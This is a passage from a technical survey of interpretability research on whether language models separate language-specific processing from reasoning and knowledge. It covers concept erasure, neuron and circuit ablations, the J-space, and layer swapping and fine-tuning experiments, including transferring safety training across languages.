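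INLP may need to remove hundreds of directions, which damages much of the other information in the activations. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaced the repeated training with a formula. It proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the property, and derived the smallest edit that makes the means equal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the two methods on grammatical relations in BERT. Removing 779 directions with INLP lowered accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%. Removing 41 directions with LEACE lowered it to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions.

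### Language remains after the projection

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to the language subspace. They estimated the subspace from the same competition problems, deleted it from four models' states on MGSM problems, and tested whether two kinds of linear probe could identify the language of new, edited states. The frozen probe, trained on unedited states, shows whether the edit broke the old way of reading the language. The retrained probe, trained on edited states, shows whether any other linear way remains.

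The table gives accuracy for one middle layer in each model after deleting ten directions. Guessing among the 11 languages would give about 9%.

| Model | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 100% |

The retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer, rank and strength tested. The result was the same for a second kind of subspace, estimated from the differences between translations of each problem, even with 100 directions deleted. With ten directions, either kind of subspace captured only 24% to 46% of the difference between translations of MGSM problems at the middle layers where capture was lowest.

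The two-number example shows how both probe results can be true. Suppose English states on the new problems are always close to (4.3, 2) and Chinese ones to (3.7, −2). A probe trained on unedited states might label a state as English if its second number is positive. After the projection the second number is always 0, so this probe labels everything as Chinese and is right half the time. A new probe trained on the projected states can still get every answer right by checking whether the first number is above 4.

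The theorem behind *LEACE* suggests why this happened. Deleting all ten directions makes the eleven means equal on the competition problems, so a new linear probe trained on those problems should fail. Punglia and colleagues trained their probe on MGSM, where the means evidently also differ in other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, in which gender can no longer be predicted across a dataset of many professions but can still be predicted among the nurses. The experiment therefore shows that a subspace estimated from one kind of text does not contain all the information about language, but it does not rule out a larger subspace that does.

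The interventions that changed the models' answers also did not delete anything. Shrinking a direction by 30% is reversible, and *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that a new linear probe can compensate for the change by adjusting its weights.

Language is easier to erase in some other networks. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, applied LEACE to the output of two models that match images with captions in many languages. Although they computed the edit from a different collection of captions than the one they tested on, a classifier's accuracy at naming the language fell from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. The models' matching accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points, and the gap between languages such as English and Swahili remained, so the language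 signal in the output did not cause that gap.

Whether the language signal hurts performance may depend on the task. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) reports that removing a language subspace from LLaMA-2-7B's states made them better for matching sentences with their translations, and that amplifying the subspace cut the score on one such test from 12.95 to 0.06. This makes sense, because anything that differs between languages makes matching harder.

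### Right answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues also tested 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the subspace, its rank, and the method and strength of the edit. They introduced a stricter measure, joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the problem. The table shows averages over 11 languages, in percent.

| Setting | Accuracy | Language fidelity | Joint accuracy |
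|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Highest accuracy (rank 10, half the standard dose) | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| Highest joint accuracy (rank 1, standard dose) | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The most accurate setting gained about 3 points, but nearly a fifth of its correct answers no longer counted because they were in the wrong language. Only three of the 37 settings improved joint accuracy, and only one of those improvements, apparently that of the rank-one edit, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of settings. Punglia and colleagues chose this edit and scored it on the same problems, so its 1.6-point gain needs to be confirmed on new problems.

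They also cut replies off at 512 tokens. Without any intervention, 79% of Telugu replies and 37% of Bengali ones reached this limit. English usually takes fewer tokens, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from models switching to English and finishing their answers, rather than from better reasoning.

These results don't directly refute those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported that fidelity rose in this model. Punglia and colleagues used the same settings for every language, whereas Zhao and colleagues' released code chooses a separate pair of strengths for each language, using a combined score for accuracy and fidelity. Punglia and colleagues could not confirm that this code produced the published numbers.

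### Changing the prompt instead of the activations

An intervention on activations might raise accuracy only because it moves the model towards English or Chinese, which were more common in its training data. To test whether this shift is enough to raise accuracy, Punglia and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the activations. Each prompt normally contained eight worked examples, a problem and a cue for the answer, all in one language. They replaced the examples and the cue with English or Chinese versions and kept the problem in its original language, one of nine others.

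English examples raised accuracy in every model by 1.1 to 6.5 points, compared with published gains of 0.9 to 2.4 points from editing the same models' activations. However, joint accuracy fell by 7 to 65 points because most replies were no longer in the language of the problem. Chinese examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3.4 points but lowered its fidelity by 95 points, and slightly reduced accuracy in two of the other models. The control shows that a change of language can produce accuracy gains as large as the published ones. It does not reproduce the rise in fidelity that Zhao and colleagues reported, so it can't fully explain their results.

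The language of the examples and the language of the answer were partly separable. When GLM-Z1-9B was given English examples but explicitly asked to answer in the problem's language, its joint accuracy was 72.5% and 72.0% in two runs. Joint accuracy was 70.4% and 73.8% with the ordinary prompt, and about 15% with English examples and no such request.

Translating the problem itself into English had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 14 to 33 points. The models could solve many problems in English that they got wrong in other languages. This could mean either that they have a shared reasoning ability that is hard to use from weaker languages, or that their reasoning ability exists only in English.

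### A subspace for logic

Removing a subspace gave a much clearer result for logic. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B to judge whether short arguments were valid, answering 1 for yes and 2 for no. For example, the correct answer is 2 for an argument that concludes "The lamp is red" from "If the lamp is red, it is warm" and "The lamp is warm."

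They did not estimate the directions from averages but trained them. At one layer, they deleted everything outside a candidate subspace:

h′ = μ + U Uᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean state over unrelated text. They adjusted U to match the model's original outputs as closely as possible, and repeated this with different ranks to find the smallest subspace that was enough to preserve those outputs. Then they did the opposite, deleting only that subspace and keeping the rest.

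In the middle layers, two directions were enough for Qwen (layer 22 of 36) and one for Gemma (layer 21 of 48). Deleting them reduced average accuracy on arguments with new content, new phrasings or invented words from between 97% and 99% to about 50%, which is chance. It hardly changed accuracy on factual questions, word recall and one-digit multiplication, or the models' predictions of ordinary text. When only these directions were kept, accuracy on the arguments stayed between 96% and 99%, while accuracy on the other tasks fell to chance or below.

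The subspace might have encoded only the choice between the labels "1" and "2". This was probably true at the last layer tested in Qwen, where deleting the subspace cut accuracy to 0% on factual questions answered with 1 or 2 but not on the same questions answered with A or B. In the middle layers, accuracy on factual questions held up after the deletion with either pair of labels.

It is less clear that the subspace performs the reasoning. In Qwen, a probe could decode an argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the deletion, and valid and invalid arguments occupied separate regions of the subspace. The deletion may therefore have removed a result that earlier layers had already computed. Deleting the subspace and keeping only the subspace both affected performance on a test of multi-step deduction, so the subspace may not be used for logical reasoning in general.

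### Why logic separated and language did not

A verdict on an argument is a yes-or-no result, so one direction can encode it, and the model needs the verdict only when answering. Language, however, is a property of every token the model reads. It affects script, vocabulary and word order, each of which can leave traces in different directions. Deleting the ten directions that distinguish the languages' mean activations in one set of texts can therefore leave plenty of other evidence of the language.

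However, the two tests are not comparable. Kean and Boix-Adsera trained their subspace for its effect on the model's answers and judged it by those answers. They did not train new probes after the deletion, so the validity of an argument might still have been decodable. Punglia and colleagues estimated their subspaces from activations and judged the deletion with new probes, which can succeed even if the model never uses the information they detect. Language is not the only case where probes can decode something that researchers cannot isolate. Academic subjects were also decodable but had no neurons of their own.

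Language looks easier to isolate when judged by what the model writes. Suppressing the language subspace made models switch to English while still solving problems. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) instead steered models toward a chosen language. It computed a vector for each language by subtracting the average over all languages from that language's mean activation, then added the desired language's vector to the model's states and subtracted the prompt language's vector. Across 18 languages, the three models tested replied in the right language more often and mostly kept their scores on other tasks.

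Even this separation may be imperfect. When asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French, Llama 3.1 named Proxima Centauri, in German. After the edit, it answered in French but named the Sun, which is correct. One example can't show that the edit caused the change in content, but overall accuracy would not reveal such changes if the edit corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

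A fair comparison would train a subspace to affect the language of the answer, delete it, and check whether the model still gives the same facts and whether a new probe can still detect the language. Neither Punglia and colleagues nor Kean and Boix-Adsera ran that experiment.

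## Linguistic ability and reasoning as separate functions

Most experiments so far compared one language with another, such as Chinese with English. Another way to divide a model is to separate linguistic ability from reasoning and knowledge. If a model used the same components for grammar and reasoning, researchers could not change its general linguistic ability without changing what it knows.

### Formal and functional competence

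Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence, which corresponds to what this report calls linguistic ability, is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. Examples are knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "dogs are asleep" is grammatical but "dogs is asleep" is not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It covers logic and mathematics, knowledge of the world (such as the capital of France), keeping track of a situation, and reasoning about other people.

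The distinction comes from neuroscience. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can often still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Brain scans of healthy people fit this, because the areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code.

Nothing in the design of a transformer imposes such a division, so it would have to emerge during training.

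### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for it with a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 invented words.
2. They recorded every number in the residual stream after every layer. In a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, this gives 131,072 units.
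3. They selected the 1% of units whose activation was most consistently larger for sentences than for invented words.

Switching off these units severely impaired all ten models tested. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units switched off, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Switching off just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three standard tests of grammar and language understanding.

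The team then looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. If these units do the reasoning, removing them should hurt performance most on the hardest maths questions. This happened in only three of ten models. A similar search for units that reason about other people's beliefs succeeded in four.

AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. The comparison with aphasia therefore fails on an important point, and the experiment doesn't show that reasoning survives the loss of language.

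Selecting units by differences in their activation may not isolate language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to pick out these units, and setting them to zero can ruin a model whatever their function. Comparing the results with those for random units doesn't solve the problem, because a random sample would rarely include them. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking a small set of critical neurons reduced scores on every benchmark to zero.

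### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues instead compared circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. They studied five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a capital or tracking which box holds an apple. The models had between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

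For each task, they wrote pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "France, whose capital," and "Italy, whose capital,". They ranked the connections by their estimated effect on the answer, then added them to the circuit in that order. Every connection outside the circuit received its values from the other prompt. They stopped when the circuit's faithfulness reached 85%:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

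Here m is the whole model's score, m_C is the circuit's score, and m_∅ is the score when every connection carries values from the other prompt. Suppose the score is the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit. If it is 4 for the whole model, −4 with values from the Italy prompt, and 2.8 for the circuit, then F = 6.8 / 8 = 0.85.

They compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the share of two circuits' combined connections that appear in both. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task another task's circuit can recover. The table shows the medians.

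| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap between circuits gives little support for a separate language system, because the circuits for two grammar tasks had almost as little in common as the circuits for a grammar task and a reasoning task. The shared parts were mostly connections between MLPs throughout the depth of the model.

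Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, suggests a partial separation. When tasks were grouped by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks clustered together, apart from the functional ones. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. However, even the circuits for different grammar tasks are far from interchangeable, since the typical circuit for one recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another.

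Other work also disagrees about whether linguistic ability is a single thing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found shared units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, using a method closer to that of AlKhamissi and colleagues. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damaged models to imitate different types of aphasia. It isolated circuits for particular language functions, such as grammatical fluency, but the resulting impairments were highly entangled.

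### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper separation. The study used larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and split reasoning into three domains that correspond to different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one relevant detail and have different answers.

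| Domain | Tasks | Example of a minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" (are) / "The key on the table" (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15 = / 86 + 16 = |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A rubber duck in the bath (floats) / an iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) / Ali lost it (sad) |

To find the neurons behind each task, they used attribution patching. Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run of the model for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a run on each version of the problem and one calculation of gradients:

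attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × gradient

The z values are the neuron's activations on the two versions. The gradient measures how much a small increase in the neuron's activation would favour the right answer over the wrong one. Suppose a neuron has the value 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and an increase of 1 would raise the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that detects the plural but does not affect the verb scores zero. A neuron with the value 3.0 in both versions also scores zero, even if the model depends on it heavily.

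Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined neurons on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 between domains. Random sets of that size would share about two, so the domains are far from separate. Even so, grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

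Next, they switched off the top neurons for one task and tested the model on the others. To switch off a neuron, they gave it the value it would have on the alternative version of the problem being tested. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
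| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. The results form a double dissociation between language and reasoning. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B explained how heat ages a rubber band. When 5% of its neurons, chosen for their importance to language, were switched off, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When physical reasoning neurons were switched off instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

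### Could shared vocabulary explain the result?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for instance, and social ones mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to these topics could produce the same pattern even if they play no part in reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can represent what words mean but can't solve most of the problems. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning from one another.

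This is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-2 did so badly because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Attribution patching looks for what differs between the versions, so it could detect little in GPT-2's reasoning, whether or not vocabulary explains the result in larger models.

The second control is more convincing. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity alone and measured how well the groups matched the four domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping by neurons scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for a model that compares sentence meanings and 0.12 for simple word counts. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity could explain. The effect of domain was much smaller after correcting for sentence meaning than after correcting for word counts, so topic probably accounts for part of the pattern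 but not all.

### How much a small set of neurons can show

The separation depends on looking only at the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which accounts for some of this convergence. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, switching off the top 5% also lowered accuracy by 16.6 points in other domains, compared with 43.0 in the same domain. Plausibly, each kind of task relies on a few specialised neurons and many more that it shares with other tasks.

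The size of the damage also depends on how researchers switch the neurons off. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative problem removes information and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. Using average values instead reduced the effect of Qwen2.5-32B's language neurons on language tasks from 19.6 points to 6.2, and the effect of its physical reasoning neurons on physical tasks from 14.9 to 1.8. The damage was still greater within each domain than outside it, but a loss of only 1.8 points suggests that the model doesn't rely on those neurons alone to reason about physics.

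Like other forms of patching, attribution patching also misses neurons that do the same work in both versions of a problem, such as those that help the model read English. The "language neurons" are therefore mainly neurons that choose between forms such as "is" and "are", and don't include most of what the model needs to understand a question. The two experiments removed different parts of linguistic ability, which could explain why removing these neurons spared reasoning, while removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units left models unable to do anything.

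Method matters even when researchers compare two languages. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The measure of neuron importance affected which language separated and how cleanly.

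### The J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a small part of the residual stream, the J-space, that Claude models use for only some kinds of thinking. The experiment did not start from a list of tasks or domains.

The method refines the logit lens, which assumes that the stream has the same format at every depth. The new version, the Jacobian lens, first corrects for changes in format:

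p = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Each layer has its own matrix J. To calculate it, the researchers measured how a small change in the stream at that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. If J left h unchanged, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens.

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in the stream. Moving the stream along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France", now or later. The J-space consists of the states that a small number of these directions can produce together. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the stream.

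The researchers then removed the ten most active directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. It could judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. Under the strongest version of this intervention, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning.

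Removing the J-space also badly damaged performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and open-ended trivia questions, so the division is not between linguistic ability and reasoning. The researchers describe it as one between flexible and automatic processing. The trivia result also fits earlier evidence that producing a fact takes more than recognising it among several options.

The model seems to use one representation to reason about which language a text is in, and something else to write in that language. When the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

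### Swapping France for China

The same kind of swap can test whether the model uses one representation of a country to answer different questions. The researchers measured how far the stream extended along the directions for "France" and "China", exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. For example, a stream that extended 3 units along "France" and 0 along "China" would then extend 0 along "France" and 3 along "China". They made the same change in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

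The effect was less reliable across a larger set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

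This result is good evidence, at least for countries, against the idea that each kind of question has its own representation of France. It is weaker evidence about where the facts are stored. After the swap, one set of weights could turn "China" into "Beijing" while an unrelated set turned the same input into "Asia". The result is therefore compatible with the finding of Elhelo and colleagues that the same fact can depend on different components in different question formats.

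### Separate reasoning without a separate world model

A model could have specialised reasoning neurons and still lack a separable world model, so where it reasons is a poor guide to where it stores facts. The experiment with 46 tasks covers skills such as addition and predicting whether an object floats, but not recall of facts such as capitals. Its closest task to factual recall, naming the category that sapphires belong to, is classed as a language task. Hanna and colleagues' study did include capitals, and the circuits for recalling them formed their own group, separate from those for the grammar tasks and the other functional tasks.

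Han and colleagues also wrote their problems in English, mathematical notation or code. A model with compartmentalised knowledge could have one set of neurons for physical reasoning in English and another for Chinese, and it would produce the same results on these tasks. To rule this out, researchers would have to use English problems to find the neurons, switch them off and test the model in Chinese.

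The J-space experiments included one such case. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"). When the researchers swapped the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"). Changing representations tied to English words therefore changed an answer in Chinese. This again fits two explanations, that the model uses shared concepts that lie near English or that it thinks in English.

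## Retraining the language layers while keeping the task skill

Fine-tuning is a more demanding test of the third premise than ablation, because researchers can try to improve a model's language-specific components and then check whether it keeps its other skills.

Studies that retrain a model's language layers have two goals. Some control the output language of a model that already knows the language but often answers in English. Others teach a model a language it barely knows. The first goal is easier, since when a model answers a French question correctly in English, only its output words need to change. In both cases, researchers need to retest the old skills after training, but some studies test only the new one.

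### Combining a language expert with a maths expert

Some methods build the separation into the model. *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes several that use adapters, small trainable modules inside a frozen model. MAD-X (2020) trains a separate adapter for each language and each task. Every layer's output passes through the language adapter and then the task adapter, so a Swahili adapter can work with a task adapter trained only on English. AdaMergeX trains adapters on pairs of language and task, then adds and subtracts them to cover new pairs. For example, the Swahili maths adapter could be English maths plus Swahili summarising minus English summarising. Because these designs impose a separation, they provide little evidence about whether ordinary training produces one.

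Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, added no new parts. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. They fine-tuned one copy on English maths problems, to make a maths expert.
2. They fine-tuned another copy on general instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese, with no maths, to make a language expert.
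3. They replaced the first three to five layers of the maths expert, and up to two of its last layers, with the same layers from the language expert. In some versions, they averaged the two experts' weights in the layers next to the join.

Bandarkar and colleagues chose these layers by comparing what each kind of training had changed. Language training mainly changed attention weights in the first and last few layers, and changed the MLPs only near the end. Maths training left the first half of the model almost untouched. When they undid the maths training in the first five and last two layers, the maths experts kept their improved scores. This direct test of the task skill suggests that what the model had learned about maths did not depend on the outer layers. Selecting rows of the weight matrices by how much they had changed worked much less well, because the maths experts needed updates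 to more than 70% to 80% of their parameters to keep their gains.

On MGSM, the school maths problems, the combined models beat the separate experts and a simple average of their weights by 10% on average across the four languages. In Swahili, they also beat models fine-tuned on a mixture of Swahili and maths. For this to work, the middle layers must be able to use the output of the new first layers, so the two experts must still have shared an internal format. This is not very surprising, since both started from the same model and trained only briefly. Averaging the layers at the join made no significant difference here, but Bandarkar and colleagues suspect it would become necessary with longer training.

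The result is stronger evidence about reading a language than about writing it. MGSM answers are numbers, so a model can answer correctly without writing good Swahili. Some of the effective versions also took none of their last layers directly from the language expert.

### Carrying safety training into other languages

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, applied the idea to safety training, which is mostly in English. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 2,000 English examples of safe behaviour, and other copies on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. To combine the safety copy with a language copy, they measured what share of each copy's total change had occurred in each layer. They took each layer from the copy with the clearly larger share, and averaged the two versions where the shares were close.

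The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged over the four languages. Gemma 3, another language model, judged the answers.

| Model | Original | Language expert | English safety expert | Combined by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 38.1 |

Language training made both models less safe, and combining the experts more than reversed this. In Llama, however, the English safety expert alone was safer than the combined model. Its English safety training had evidently carried over to the other languages, and the combined model kept part of the effect. In Qwen, the safety training hardly carried over, and combining the experts brought only a small gain. In Swahili, the combined Qwen model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the original (74.3% against 72.9%).

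The Swahili figures are unreliable. Gemma 3 rated 55.9% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge, Qwen3Guard, rated 14.7% unsafe. On a sample of 50 answers, the two judges agreed with human labels 64% and 70% of the time.

Shin and Hwang tested the models' other skills afterwards. Averaged over the four languages, the combined Llama scored 50.2% on MGSM, compared with 48.8% for the language experts and 51.5% for the original model. On exam questions in Korean, Bengali and Swahili, the combined model scored 36.0%, the language experts 35.3% and the original 37.3%. The combined model was 1.3 points below the original on both tests, while the language experts were 2.7 points below on MGSM and 2.0 on the exam questions.

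### Right answers in English

Rahmati and colleagues studied how training in one language affects answers in another. They fine-tuned three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to answer general knowledge questions without supporting text. The questions were the same in seven languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The facts needed for the test questions did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the models had to recall them from their original training.

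Their metric, the CoCo-CoLa ratio (short for "correct concept, correct language"), measures how often a correct answer is also in the language of the question:

ratio = correct answers in the question's language / (correct answers in that language + correct answers in English)

They calculated it only for questions whose answers differ between the two languages. "Paris", for instance, is the same word in French and English, so it would not show which language the model had chosen. The table gives results in percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Total accuracy counts correct answers in either language.

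| Question language | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned in English | Fine-tuned in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Total accuracy | 20.6 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| | CoCo-CoLa ratio | 52.5 | 14.7 | 89.5 |
| Hindi | Total accuracy | 15.8 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| | CoCo-CoLa ratio | 31.9 | 10.0 | 77.5 |
| Spanish | Total accuracy | 19.2 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| | CoCo-CoLa ratio | 61.7 | 15.8 | 89.2 |

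Fine-tuning in English tripled the model's accuracy on French questions, but most of its correct answers were in English. It answered 62.6% of the questions correctly and gave only 14.7% of those answers in French, so it answered about 9% of the questions correctly in French. A test that accepted only French answers would have missed most of what the model could recall.

However, the knowledge was only partly shared. For a typical pair of languages, a model that answered a question correctly in at least one language answered it correctly in both about 60% of the time. For example, if a model answered 40 questions correctly in each language, 30 of them would be the same. Some of the mismatch may come from chance or from how the answers were translated, and some may reflect knowledge that the model can reach from only one language.

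Rahmati and colleagues then took the models fine-tuned in English and retrained only some of their layers on another language. In the two smaller models, retraining the later layers (the last 6 of 16 in the smallest) worked better than retraining earlier ones. It came close to full fine-tuning in the new language, and for Hindi it did better. In the largest model, the choice of layers made less difference to accuracy. The early layers had not been fine-tuned in the new language, so they must already have been able to supply most of what the later layers needed to answer. The team tested the retrained models only on questions in the new language, so it is unclear whether they still answered English questions as well as before.

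### Controlling the output language with a few layers

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail. It can answer in the right language but get the task wrong (the multilingual transfer bottleneck), or get the task right but answer in the wrong language (the language consistency bottleneck). The separable world-model hypothesis suggests a different remedy for each, because only the second failure clearly lies in the language-specific components. The first could come from misreading the question or from missing knowledge.

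They tested Qwen3-32B and BLOOM-7.1B with four kinds of prompt: one entirely in the target language, one with English instructions and the question in the target language, one that added wrong answers in English, and one that offered the correct answer in both languages. On exam questions in six languages, switching from target-language to English instructions raised Qwen's accuracy from 51.8% to 60.5%, but its language fidelity fell from 45.2% to 8.4%. English instructions therefore helped Qwen answer correctly but made it much less likely to reply in the right language, much as English examples did in the experiments of Punglia and colleagues.

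Tamo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the final layers, between 3% and 5% of the parameters. Language fidelity rose above 98% in all six languages, about the same as after fine-tuning the whole model. They report no loss of task accuracy. This is weak evidence for BLOOM, which had scored only 15.8% on the exam questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen started with much higher accuracy, so its result is better evidence that a model's choice of language can change while its task skill stays the same.

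Both models' original training included extensive text in most of these languages. Tamo and colleagues trained the models to use a language they had already learned, so the results don't show that training a few final layers would be enough to teach a new one.

### Teaching a new language through the outer layers

In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) tried to teach Llama 2 7B two Indonesian languages, Javanese and Sundanese, using 52,000 instructions translated into each language with Google Translate. They trained different numbers of layers, starting from the input end, the output end or both, and froze the rest.

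Training the last ten layers was enough for the model to translate words into Javanese accurately, while training the first ten brought no improvement. For translation out of Javanese, training the first layers mattered and training the last ones helped very little. The second premise predicts this division between components that read a language and components that write it.

The CogSym method trains an equal number of layers at each end of the model. Training only the first four and last four of the 32 layers, plus the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back, brought the model within 2% to 3% of full fine-tuning on translation, sentiment and language comprehension. Moving the eight trained layers towards the middle made the results steadily worse. On word translation, training the middle eight was little better than no training. The pattern was the same with LoRA. Choosing layers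 by their number of language-specific neurons worked poorly, because it favored layers near the output and neglected the early layers that process the input language.

Training the two ends one after the other also worked, but the end trained first lost some of its skill. When Salim and colleagues trained the last layers and then the first, the model became almost 10% worse at translating into Javanese. So two groups of layers can interfere even if they share no weights, presumably because the last layers had adapted to signals that changed when the first layers were trained.

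Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found neurons in Llama 3 8B that seem to convert input into a representation shared across languages. They looked for neurons whose output moves a sentence's representation towards this shared space. Normally, a sentence and its translation have much more similar representations than two unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 of these neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced this difference, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off such neurons also damaged reasoning, as expected if the middle layers no longer received the question in a usable form.

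Salim and colleagues report that the training did not harm the model's other languages. They did not test its maths, reasoning or general knowledge, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to use a language through its outer layers, but not that it keeps its other skills.

### Tuning only the language neurons

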